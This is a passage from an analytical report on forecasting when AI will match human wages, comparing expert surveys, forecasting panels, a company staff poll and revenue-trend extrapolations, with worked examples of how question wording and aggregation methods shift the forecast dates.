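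Secondary sources can misstate the survey question. Sarma and colleagues attach the 2047 date to HLMI, but they describe HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The survey asked about a much harder milestone, when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A forecaster who relied on the paper's description would think that AI researchers expected only typical human competence in 2047.

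### Why the answers are 56 years apart

Logically, FAOL shouldn't come after HLMI. Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 should give FAOL at least a 50% chance by then.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different people, so no respondent contradicted themselves. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL one. AI Impacts assigned them at random, so differences between the two groups are very unlikely to explain a gap this large, and something about the questions must be responsible.

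One possible explanation is that people don't think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks. They may picture a task as an item on a to-do list, and a job as all the items plus the work of deciding what goes on the list. Current AI results give this some support, since agents do much better on OpenAI's neatly specified professional tasks than on whole freelance projects. But "every task" ought to include complicated tasks like running a project. Even if it didn't, half a century is a very long time for AI to progress from doing every part of a job to doing the whole job.

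Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may think of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. Their own data are evidence against this. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts, entertainment and media (39). Some of these jobs, especially surgery, require manual skill, but none of the top five categories was a manual trade. AI researchers who put full automation in the next century seem to have been thinking more of jobs like their own than of manual trades.

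The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, people in the FAOL group estimated when machines could take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be especially difficult to automate. The HLMI group didn't answer these questions first. People in the FAOL group probably allowed for the difficult job they had just named, whereas those in the HLMI group may have read "every task" and thought of nearly every task.

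If that is what happened, the FAOL date is the more careful answer to the literal question, but the HLMI date is closer to when AI will be able to do most work, which is what a wage forecaster wants to know. AI Impacts could test this explanation by giving half of the HLMI group the same warm-up.

The HLMI question also includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question doesn't. Suppose researchers think full automation has an 85% chance of arriving by 2116 if nothing goes badly wrong. For the overall chance to be only 50%, they would have to put the chance of a disruption that prevents it at about 41%, since 0.59 × 0.85 is 0.50. That would be a very pessimistic view of the next century, so the assumption probably accounts for only part of the gap.

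Finally, some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and predicted when employers will replace everyone. Portfolio reports that after four rounds of the survey, its researchers still don't know why the gap is so large.

The gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts has shrunk in years, but not in proportion. In 2022 the FAOL group expected to wait 142 years, 3.7 times as long as the 38 years the HLMI group expected. The ratio was 3.9 in 2023 and 4.1 in 2024. Whatever separates the two questions therefore seems to multiply the expected wait by about four, and the dates have moved closer together mainly because both waits have become shorter.

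### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks every question about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will be until HLMI is that likely to have arrived. The other half get fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years from now, and estimate the chance that HLMI will have arrived by each.

The two versions of the question should produce the same date, but in 2023 people who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, around 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, around 2057. The version that fixes the years and asks for probabilities has produced later dates in every round Grace and colleagues have analysed so far. They don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally to get the published date of 2047.

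A forecaster comparing this date with one from another survey should therefore check how the other survey worded its question. If it asked only for years, the fair 2023 figure to compare it with is 2040. The 13-year fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 holds despite this problem, because even the version of the question that produced the later date in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the two versions combined gave in 2022.

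Many of the answers also look like rough guesses. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance of full automation, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. These numbers are round and each is double the last, which suggests that people were choosing an order of magnitude.

### How thousands of answers become one date

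No single respondent's answer is the headline date. AI Impacts calculates it in two steps.

It first turns each person's three answers into a smooth curve that shows the probability of HLMI by every future year. This is a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, shape and scale. The curve begins at zero on the date of the survey and climbs towards 100%.

AI Impacts then averages the curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI arrives within t years, and there are n people, the combined probability is

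F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

The headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%.

In an invented survey, three people give HLMI a 50% chance within 10, 20 and 100 years respectively. Each person's probability of HLMI within t years follows the simplest kind of gamma curve, 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years until that person's 50% point.

| | Within 10 years | Within 23 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
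|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a 10-year median | 50% | 80% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Person with a 20-year median | 29% | 55% | 82% | 97% |
| Person with a 100-year median | 7% | 15% | 29% | 50% |
| Average | 29% | 50% | 69% | 82% |

The headline figure would be 23 years. Taking the middle person's median would give 20 years, and averaging the three medians would give 43. All three are reasonable summaries of the same answers, so the figure in a claim like "researchers expect HLMI in 23 years" depends partly on how the answers were summarized.

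Averaging the curves has the advantage that one extreme answer can't move the headline very far. If the most sceptical person had said 1,000 years instead of 100, the average of the medians would rise from 43 years to 343, but the headline would rise only from 23 to 28. The late end of the combined curve is much more sensitive to extreme answers. In the original example, the curve takes about 175 years to reach 90%, almost entirely because of one sceptic.

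The early end of the average curve has a similar problem. In the 2023 survey, the average chance of HLMI by 2027 was 10%. Nearly all the researchers could have thought there was a 10% chance, or a tenth could have been sure of it while the rest thought it impossible. The average would be the same in both cases.

The choice of curve matters most for people who never gave a median. Suppose someone in the fixed-years group gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 25% within 50. The simple curve used above fits these answers to within about one percentage point and extrapolates to a 50% chance at 120 years. A lognormal curve, another common choice, fits them about equally well but extrapolates to 153 years.

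This makes the FAOL date less solid than the HLMI one. In 2023 the fixed-years group usually considered no year later than 2073, which is 43 years before the headline FAOL date of 2116. If someone in that group gave full automation less than a 50% chance by 2073, their median came from the fitted curve. Gamma curves also always approach 100%, so they can't represent the view that there is a real chance full automation will never happen.

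*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the survey and points out that both steps require judgement. Its analysis gives a 20% chance by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103, that machines can do all tasks or all occupations. The usual analysis of the HLMI answers gives a 50% chance by 2047. At least part of the difference comes from the much later FAOL answers. Depending on which result they saw, readers would think that researchers either were evenly split on whether this would happen by the late 2040s or considered it unlikely.

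His range is 55 years wide, which reflects what researchers believe better than a single year would. A larger survey doesn't narrow it. With 2,778 respondents, AI Impacts can measure the average opinion quite precisely, but individual opinions remain just as far apart.

### What moved the dates

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years by December 2024. Researchers' expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

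AI Impacts added four publication venues in 2023, so a change in respondents might have caused the big drop, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions. The FAOL date also fell by 48 years, which was statistically significant among respondents who had answered with years, the only group they tested.

Oddly, the expected dates for specific tasks hardly moved. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, and their expected dates came forward by only one year on average, with eleven moving later. If researchers chose a date for "every task" by estimating when AI would manage the hardest ones, the HLMI date should have moved about as little as the task dates did.

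One defense of the researchers is that ChatGPT could do many things without special training for each. Seeing one system do so much is a reason to expect AI to master the remaining tasks at about the same time, even if the date for any particular task stays the same. But the 2023 answers are also hard to reconcile in another way. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050, although AI solved one in 2026. Their 2050 date is three years later than their date for machines that do everything better than people. Different people answered the two questions, and some may not count a famous unsolved problem as a task that human workers do. Still, the HLMI date seems to reflect a general impression of how fast AI is moving more than a calculation from dates for individual tasks.

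The HLMI date has moved earlier in every round. A good forecaster's dates should move in both directions over time, because a forecaster who expects next year's evidence to move the date earlier should move it now. Either AI has repeatedly surprised researchers, or they have been slow to take in what they already knew. At the pace of the last change, five years in about fourteen months, a survey in December 2026 would give a date of around 2033. This is only an extrapolation, and four surveys are too few to establish a trend, but it shows how outdated 2042 could be as a summary of researchers' current views.

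### The last tenth of paid work

In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked AI researchers a question more closely related to wages. They asked when AI would be able to do certain shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do, rather than all of them. The median answers were 25 years (2043) for 90% of these tasks and 50 years (2068) for 99%.

These answers predate ChatGPT, so the dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between them is more useful. Researchers expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. If that pattern still holds, a question about "every task" or "every occupation" mostly measures how long people expect the last few per cent to take, and those last few per cent matter little to an employer deciding whether to hire.

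This also suggests a crude way to adapt the HLMI date. If researchers expect AI to be able to do 90% of paid tasks in half the time it needs to reach practically all of them, the 18-year wait in the December 2024 survey shrinks to nine years, which gives a date of 2033 or 2034. This calculation applies a ratio from one group of researchers in 2018 to a different group in 2024, and it assumes that "every task" in one survey means about the same as "99%" in the other, so it is weak evidence for any particular year. But it shows that the HLMI answers are compatible with AI doing most paid work well before the 2040s.

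### Who did not answer

With a response rate of 10%, the average view of all the researchers invited depends mostly on the 90% who didn't reply. If respondents give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and everyone else would have said 40%, the average for the whole group would be 41%. Readers can't tell from the answers alone whether the two groups differ in this way.

AI Impacts tries to prevent such differences. Its *FAQ* describes payments of about $50, several reminders and an invitation that gives the subject only as "the future of AI progress". The FAQ also compares these methods with those of O'Donovan and colleagues, who surveyed an even larger group of AI researchers with a response rate of 4%. It criticizes them for, among other things, apparently excluding 20% of the completed surveys. AI Impacts dropped 23% of the answers in its own December 2024 round, though it had a good reason, which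 was to remove people who should not have been invited.

AI Impacts mostly defends its results on the risk of human extinction, and shows convincingly that they weren't caused by worried researchers being more likely to respond. For dates, the clearest evidence of bias suggests that the survey's forecasts are slightly too late. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were 84% as likely as the average to respond in 2023, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. If they were half of those invited, they would be 42% of the respondents. Correcting for the missing eight percentage points would make the date earlier by roughly 0.08 × 11 years, or a little under one year.

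Other biases are harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. But Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. These staff see the strongest models first and know what they cost to run, but they also have a financial interest in believing that the models will soon be very valuable. Including more of them would probably make the forecast dates earlier, though it isn't obvious how much of that change would come from better information.

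The age of the answers is easier to deal with. The results were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and some headlines in September 2026 treated them as new, though the Czech technology site SMARTmania mentioned the delay in its report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. If the price of a given level of AI performance kept falling 13-fold a year, it fell about 90-fold in those 21 months. A forecaster should treat the survey's 2042 date as an opinion from 2024, when people answered it.

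### Did anyone think about the cost?

The words "more cheaply" are the only reason to use these surveys for a forecast about wages, but they are easy to overlook. The HLMI question gives no wage to beat, no price for computing, and no rule on whether to count the cost of training the model. The respondents are machine learning experts who have published at venues such as NeurIPS, and they may not know what people in other jobs, such as bookkeepers, earn. A respondent who assumes that human-level ability and human-level cost will arrive together, the mistake Grace warned of in 2015, would give the same date with or without the words about cost.

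AI Impacts could test whether the phrase "and more cheaply" affects the forecasts by leaving it out of the question for a random half of the respondents. If the date stayed the same, the survey would be a forecast of ability alone, and a forecaster would have to add the time it takes for the price to fall. At recent rates of decline, an AI that started at a hundred times the human cost would match it in two or three years, provided that it worked unaided. That delay is small compared with the 17-year gap between the two ways of asking for a date, or the 56-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations.

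## Reading panels of experts, economists and trained forecasters

AI Impacts asks when machines will do every task more cheaply than people. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at desk work while costing no more than five times as much. Of the large survey questions, this one comes closest to a forecast stated as a multiple of a human wage.

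The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025. It surveys the same people every month for a planned three years, whereas AI Impacts looks for a new set of researchers for each survey. LEAP started with about 340 experts: 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry workers and 68 economists. It also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions.

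In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that runs up to 10, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, the results also show that some individuals changed their forecasts much more than the averages suggest. 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

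### A question with a price in it

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that exceeds the 2025 performance of a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, under a definition of arrival that involves a vote. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give 80%, and their median date is 2047. Both median dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the overall 50% dates are later.

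The price ceiling probably has little effect on the answer, since at recent rates AI prices would fall from five times human pay to parity within about a year. The words "every occupation" matter far more, as "every task" does in the AI Impacts question. AI that did all other desk work cheaply but couldn't match the best tenth of trial lawyers would not qualify. The 2050 date is therefore for the desk job that is hardest for AI to match, and wage parity in most desk work should come earlier, perhaps much earlier. The definition excludes physical work, so the date doesn't cover it.

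Anyone quoting the date should also check which definition it uses. A footnote in the institute's own summary describes the milestone as AI that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is harder to meet than the 90th percentile and doesn't include a price.

The experts gave late dates for AGI despite expecting substantial progress in the next few years. In the same round, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, by 2030. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. Before the survey closed, a new model came close to what the experts had forecast for the end of 2026. The median expert therefore expects a gap of at least 20 years between AI that can do a day's programming and AI that beats excellent professionals in every desk job.

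Panellists can give similar forecasts for very different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round in which some panellists attributed the boom in company valuations and data centres to a bubble. Others expected better agents to let companies increase their revenue dramatically without hiring more people, which amounts to predicting a high output multiple. If events showed which group was right, many of the panel's forecasts could change at once.

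### Forecasting a vote

LEAP asks its panellists when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI will exist. They give the probability that this agreement will come before 2100, and the year in which it will come if it does. A panellist who expects AI to meet the definition in 2040, but thinks that colleagues will need five years to be convinced, should answer 2045.

The panel's vote is likely to come somewhat late, because the definition covers every desk occupation and nobody is going to test them all. The panel could also vote too early, on a general impression that AI has become very good. LEAP is a three-year project, so a vote in 2050 is hypothetical unless somebody keeps the panel going.

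Answers about a future vote are easy to misreport. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The first version of LEAP's 2025 report misstated this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, and the institute corrected the text after readers pointed out the error.

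A share of the vote can be a long way from a probability. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the others to vote "rapid", and would then answer 20%. Let p be the chance of rapid progress, r the share of votes for "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and s the share if it isn't. The expected share of the vote is

v = p × r + (1 − p) × s

so the chance of rapid progress is p = (v − s) ÷ (r − s). The table shows what an answer of 23% would mean for four panellists with different opinions of the panel.

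| Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Votes for "rapid" if it isn't | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

LEAP didn't ask for r and s, so nobody can convert the published figure into a probability. Some panellists probably also misread the question and gave their own probability, as one superforecaster later admitted doing.

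The institute chose this wording because in 2030 it can count the votes and score everyone's forecast, whereas "was progress rapid?" has no official answer. That is a good reason to include such a question, but the institute could easily have asked for the plain probability too. The later AGI question is better because it does ask for a probability. A headline like "experts expect AGI in 2050" would still leave out both the vote and the assumption that AGI arrives at all.

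### Three scenarios for 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a separate study, did collect probabilities for three very similar scenarios. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

Participants spent eight hours on the survey on average, much longer than usual, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Because the survey took so much work, only 3% of the economists and AI experts invited finished it (147 of 4,866). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same study, calls the economists "leading", but only two of the 69 came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names that the researchers had invited. Respondents were also younger and more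 often European than the economists invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers for experience and region, which made little difference.

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. They cover research, creative work and robots as well as office work, but the parts about paid jobs are the most useful here:

- Slow: AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
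- Moderate: AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days.
- Rapid: AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

Participants could count an ability as achieved only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. The scenarios therefore require a cost ratio of 1 or less, which is closer to wage parity than the ratio of up to 5 that LEAP's AGI question allows.

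On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters were a little more cautious, with 45.0% on slow and 12.6% on rapid. The public gave rapid 18.1%. AI experts put 62% on moderate and rapid together, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

Taken literally, this answer means the average economist thinks AI will probably be able to do a week of freelance programming for no more than a human's fee by the end of 2030. It should be given somewhat less weight than that, because participants were judging which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best overall match. Somebody who expected excellent software agents and useless robots might have chosen either "slow" or "moderate". Still, 2030 is much earlier than 2050, and most of the difference must come from the milestones, since the earlier date is for a single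 trade that suits AI well and the later one is for every desk job.

The same people then forecast the economy, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives the median forecasts. Growth is the average yearly increase in US output over five years, which was 2.4% in 2025. Participation is the share of adults working or looking for work, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

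| Group | Growth 2025–29, overall | Growth 2025–29, if rapid | Growth 2045–49, overall | Growth 2045–49, if rapid | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation in 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% |

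All four groups expect growth to stay close to its current rate. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists forecast growth at a rate the United States last sustained for a decade in the 1990s, and labor force participation at a level last seen in the 1960s, before most women had paid jobs. Karger and colleagues compare participation under rapid and slow progress, and attribute about 10 million lost jobs in 2050 to AI in the rapid scenario.

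Individual economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%, and for participation from 45.5% to 61%. These ranges understate the whole group's uncertainty because they run from the median lower limit to the median upper limit, which leaves out much of the disagreement between economists. Pooling the forecasts widens the participation range to between 44.8% and 64.7%. The range between LEAP's AGI quartiles, 2039 and 2065, may be too narrow for the same reason. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in LEAP forecasts. AI Impacts averages everyone's curves, so its spread includes this disagreement and isn't directly comparable.

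### How very capable AI could leave growth modest

The economists most often explained their growth forecasts by saying that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity. Economists also mentioned shortages of chips and energy, the years it takes to build a data centre, trade wars, an ageing population and falling immigration. Some pointed out that no developed economy has ever kept up double-digit growth.

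This unevenness can limit growth even when AI costs almost nothing. Suppose AI takes over a share h of all the work in the economy for free, the people who used to do that work move to the remaining work, and every product needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. Output can then rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − h), because people still have to do the rest.

| Share of work AI takes over | Rise in output | Extra growth per year if it takes 20 years |
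|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5 points |
| 90% | 10 times | 12 points |

The economists' forecasts imply that the US economy in 2050 would produce $54.7 trillion a year in the rapid scenario, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion they imply overall. That difference matches the top row of the table, as if AI took over an extra fifth of the work by 2050 and people stayed as necessary as ever for everything else.

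The main objection to the economists' forecast concerns the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no more than human cost. If machines could do nearly all the work, a shortage of human labour would hold back very little production, and companies could add workers by building chips and robots. Karger and colleagues review theoretical models in which AI automates both production and research. In these models, more output pays for more machines, better ideas make the machines more productive, and growth keeps accelerating. They also cite an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that growth has about a 50% chance of becoming explosive by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. Survey participants with the highest growth forecasts reasoned similarly, and expected AI-driven scientific breakthroughs to outweigh demographic and political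 problems.

Slow adoption could explain the economists' growth forecast for 2030, when the scenario's AI would be brand new, but it doesn't explain their forecast for the late 2040s well. If they thought AI's effects were large but delayed, their forecast for the rapid scenario should climb steeply over those 20 years, but it rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. The AI experts' forecast rises from 3.7% to 5.3%, which fits the history of electricity better. The economists must be relying on permanent bottlenecks, on headwinds that get worse, or on a strong intuition that rich countries grow at 2% to 4% whatever happens. That intuition has a very good record, but it hasn't been tested in an economy where capital can do the work of people.

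The economists' job forecasts raise a similar doubt. Even in the rapid scenario, they expect white-collar work to make up 20% to 21% of the labour force in 2050, about the same as in 2025. In that scenario, AI would by then have outperformed every paralegal and clerical worker for 20 years, at the same cost or less. Superforecasters expect the share to fall to 16%, and AI experts expect 18%.

A low growth forecast doesn't imply a late date for wage parity on the cost ratio. The average economist considers human-cost AI software engineers likely by 2030 and still expects 2.5% growth. Slow growth does constrain the wage-bill ratio, because it limits how much AI can earn. If pay makes up 60% of the economists' $43.7 trillion, American workers would earn about $26 trillion in 2050. If rapid progress added $11 trillion and AI companies collected all of it, the wage-bill ratio would be about 0.4.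 To bring it to 1, another $7.6 trillion would have to move from workers to AI companies, cutting workers' total pay by 29%. The economists' median forecasts are therefore hard to square with AI earning as much as the American workforce by 2050, even if rapid progress happens on schedule.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the economy of 2050 mainly because they expected very capable AI to affect it differently, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would exist. Settling the dates of technical milestones would therefore leave most of the economic disagreement unresolved.

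### Jobs and pay on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus, an online platform open to anyone, also expect employment to change slowly at first. The median forecasts on its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* put US employment 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3% over the decade, which Metaculus treats as a forecast with little or no AI. The Metaculus median for 2035 is about 7% below that baseline.

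The forecasters expect total hours worked to fall by more than employment, because they also expect the working week to shorten by nearly two hours. If employment fell 4% and the week went from 38 hours to 36, total hours would fall by 9%.

The forecasters still expect median wages to rise. AI could be competing with workers on price even so, because the median can rise when low earners lose their jobs. If five people earn $20, $30, $40, $50 and $60 an hour, the median is $40. If AI replaces the two who earn least, the median becomes $50, although nobody has had a raise. Something like this could well happen, since the forecasters expect unemployment among new graduates to more than double by 2035. Forecasters who use official wage data for the human side of the cost ratio should therefore use the wages of particular occupations.

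The forecasters' reasons suggest that 2035 is much less certain than 2030. One expects AI-first companies to take several years to displace older ones, and notes that jobs in photographic processing took five years to halve even though the technology behind them was already obsolete. Another expects many jobs to survive until 2030 because some part of each still needs a person, but thinks that by 2035 AI will have improved enough to cause mass unemployment. The median of minus 4% falls between outcomes like mass unemployment and outcomes in which little changes.

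Metaculus forecasters compete for prizes and places on accuracy leaderboards but don't stake money, and five professionals with strong records have to explain their forecasts. These are better incentives than most surveys offer, but they work best on questions that resolve soon, because someone who is badly wrong about 2035 won't find out for nine years.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

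People at leading AI companies use the newest models every day, and they benefit if others believe in those models. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, compares survey answers from the company's staff and US adults. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff in August 2026, and the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 adults mostly the same questions.

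NDTV reports that the staff expect AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers expect it to be able to do 28% of theirs. More than half of the staff expect at least 80%, compared with 5% of workers. These answers don't cover price, so they are evidence about ability and only indirectly about wages.

Different jobs explain some of the gap, since many Americans do physical work. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that Americans in computing, engineering and science expect 33%, and the regular AI users among them expect 40%. Comparing the staff with this last group closes only 12 points of the 47-point gap.

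About a quarter of both the staff and the public think current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten of the staff expect AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

The staff have a conflict of interest, because any who owned Anthropic shares would gain if investors believed that AI was about to do most knowledge work. The poll took place three months before the shares began trading. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based largely on what the world's knowledge workers earn.

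Selection seems a more likely source of bias than deliberate exaggeration, which is probably not the main problem. People who wanted to talk up their product would presumably have overrated what it can do today. But people who think AI will soon do most work have more reason to join Anthropic than people who don't. Working in the industry doesn't seem to be enough on its own to shift forecasts. In LEAP's first three rounds, industry experts, about a quarter of whom worked for five leading AI companies, made much the same forecasts as economists and computer scientists.

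The public also has something at stake. People may not like to think that a machine could do their job, and those who have never used AI at work have little experience on which to base a forecast.

Some reports of the poll include growth forecasts that were calculated by a model, not made by the respondents. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* gives them as 17.1% in 2030 for the staff and 5.4% for US adults. The researchers fed each person's answers about AI into Anthropic's economic model and published the median results. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly for a growth forecast, the median was 2.4%. The samples and dates differ a little, but most of the difference between 2.4% and 5.4% probably comes from the model. Either people don't see what their beliefs about AI imply, or the model leaves out delays and bottlenecks that they expect.

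The poll also can't reveal any disagreement about how the economy works if everyone's answers go through the same model. This limitation matters because the poll's result looks like the opposite of what Karger and colleagues found. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, beliefs about how much time AI saves contribute most to the gap in implied growth. Sacher and colleagues do have some separate evidence that the two groups think alike about how the economy works. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the relationship is about equally strong.

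Most of the staff expect US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most American workers expect about 8% or less. The rate was 4.2% in June 2026. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the report, wrote in July that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year, according to IBTimes UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'*. If McCrory and most of the staff are both right, unemployment will have to rise by nearly eight percentage points between mid-2027 and the end of 2030.

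## Extending trends in revenue and in task length

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend instead of asking people for a date. They choose a quantity that has been growing, decide what level of it would amount to matching human wages, and calculate when the trend will reach that level. AI revenue is the obvious choice because it is measured in dollars and leads directly to the wage-bill ratio. The length of task that AI can complete is another popular choice and has grown very regularly, but turning it into a date for wages requires several extra assumptions.

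### Revenue and the assumption about slowing growth

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an article for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) forecasts when AI revenue will equal the yearly pay for all work that people could do remotely. He assumes that AI will have automated remote work by that point. American workers receive about 60% of the country's output as pay, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so the US total for these jobs is about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the world total would be about $30 trillion if every country had the same mix of jobs. Most countries have a smaller share of desk jobs, so Erdil lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

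He then extended the trend in revenue at NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, from April 2025. At a constant percentage growth rate, revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, around 2032 or 2033. But since early 2023 it had been growing by a roughly constant amount, about $80 billion a year. At that pace it would need about 250 years, which Erdil considers far too pessimistic. His preferred forecast lies between the two and assumes the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His median for the full automation of remote work is about 20 years, or 2045, and he gives it a 30% chance of happening within ten.

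The same method works for the wage-bill ratio, with the pay of all the world's workers as the target. Assuming a round figure of $100 billion a year for AI revenue today and $55 trillion for the world's wage bill, revenue has to grow 550-fold, or about nine doublings. If it triples every year, each doubling takes ln(2)/ln(3), or 0.63 years, and revenue reaches $55 trillion in ln(550)/ln(3), or 5.7 years. With Erdil's slowdown, the first doubling takes 0.63 years, but each later one takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. The ninth doubling alone takes almost 11 years, and the total is about 37 years.

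With the same starting point and target, the date is 2032 or 2063, depending on how fast revenue growth slows. The table shows other rates of slowdown. Every row starts at $100 billion in revenue, initially growing at a rate that would triple it in a year.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years to $20 trillion | Years to $55 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 9.1 |
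| 20% | 11 | 17 |
| 30% | 21 | 37 |
| 40% | 47 | 99 |
| 50% (the same dollar increase every year) | 126 | 346 |

The assumption about slowing growth affects the result most. If growth is steady, raising the revenue threshold from $20 trillion to $55 trillion adds only 11 months, but with a 30% slowdown it adds 15 years. The initial growth rate matters less than the slowdown. If revenue starts by doubling each year instead of tripling, every duration in the table becomes about 1.6 times as long.

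Erdil argues that the exact figure of 30% isn't essential, because any slowdown would lead to a multi-decade timeline. But the table suggests that his own endpoint would be seven years away with a slowdown of 10% per doubling, and eleven years away with 20%.

Erdil's main historical example is the internet. The total revenue of internet companies grew from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about once a year. After the dotcom crash, growth slowed about tenfold, and revenue has since doubled at most twice after inflation. This is good evidence that very fast growth can end, but weaker evidence for the gradual slowdown in his forecast, because internet revenue grew at full speed for ten doublings and then slowed abruptly. If AI revenue follows the same pattern, the date will depend on when the crash comes, which a smooth curve can't predict.

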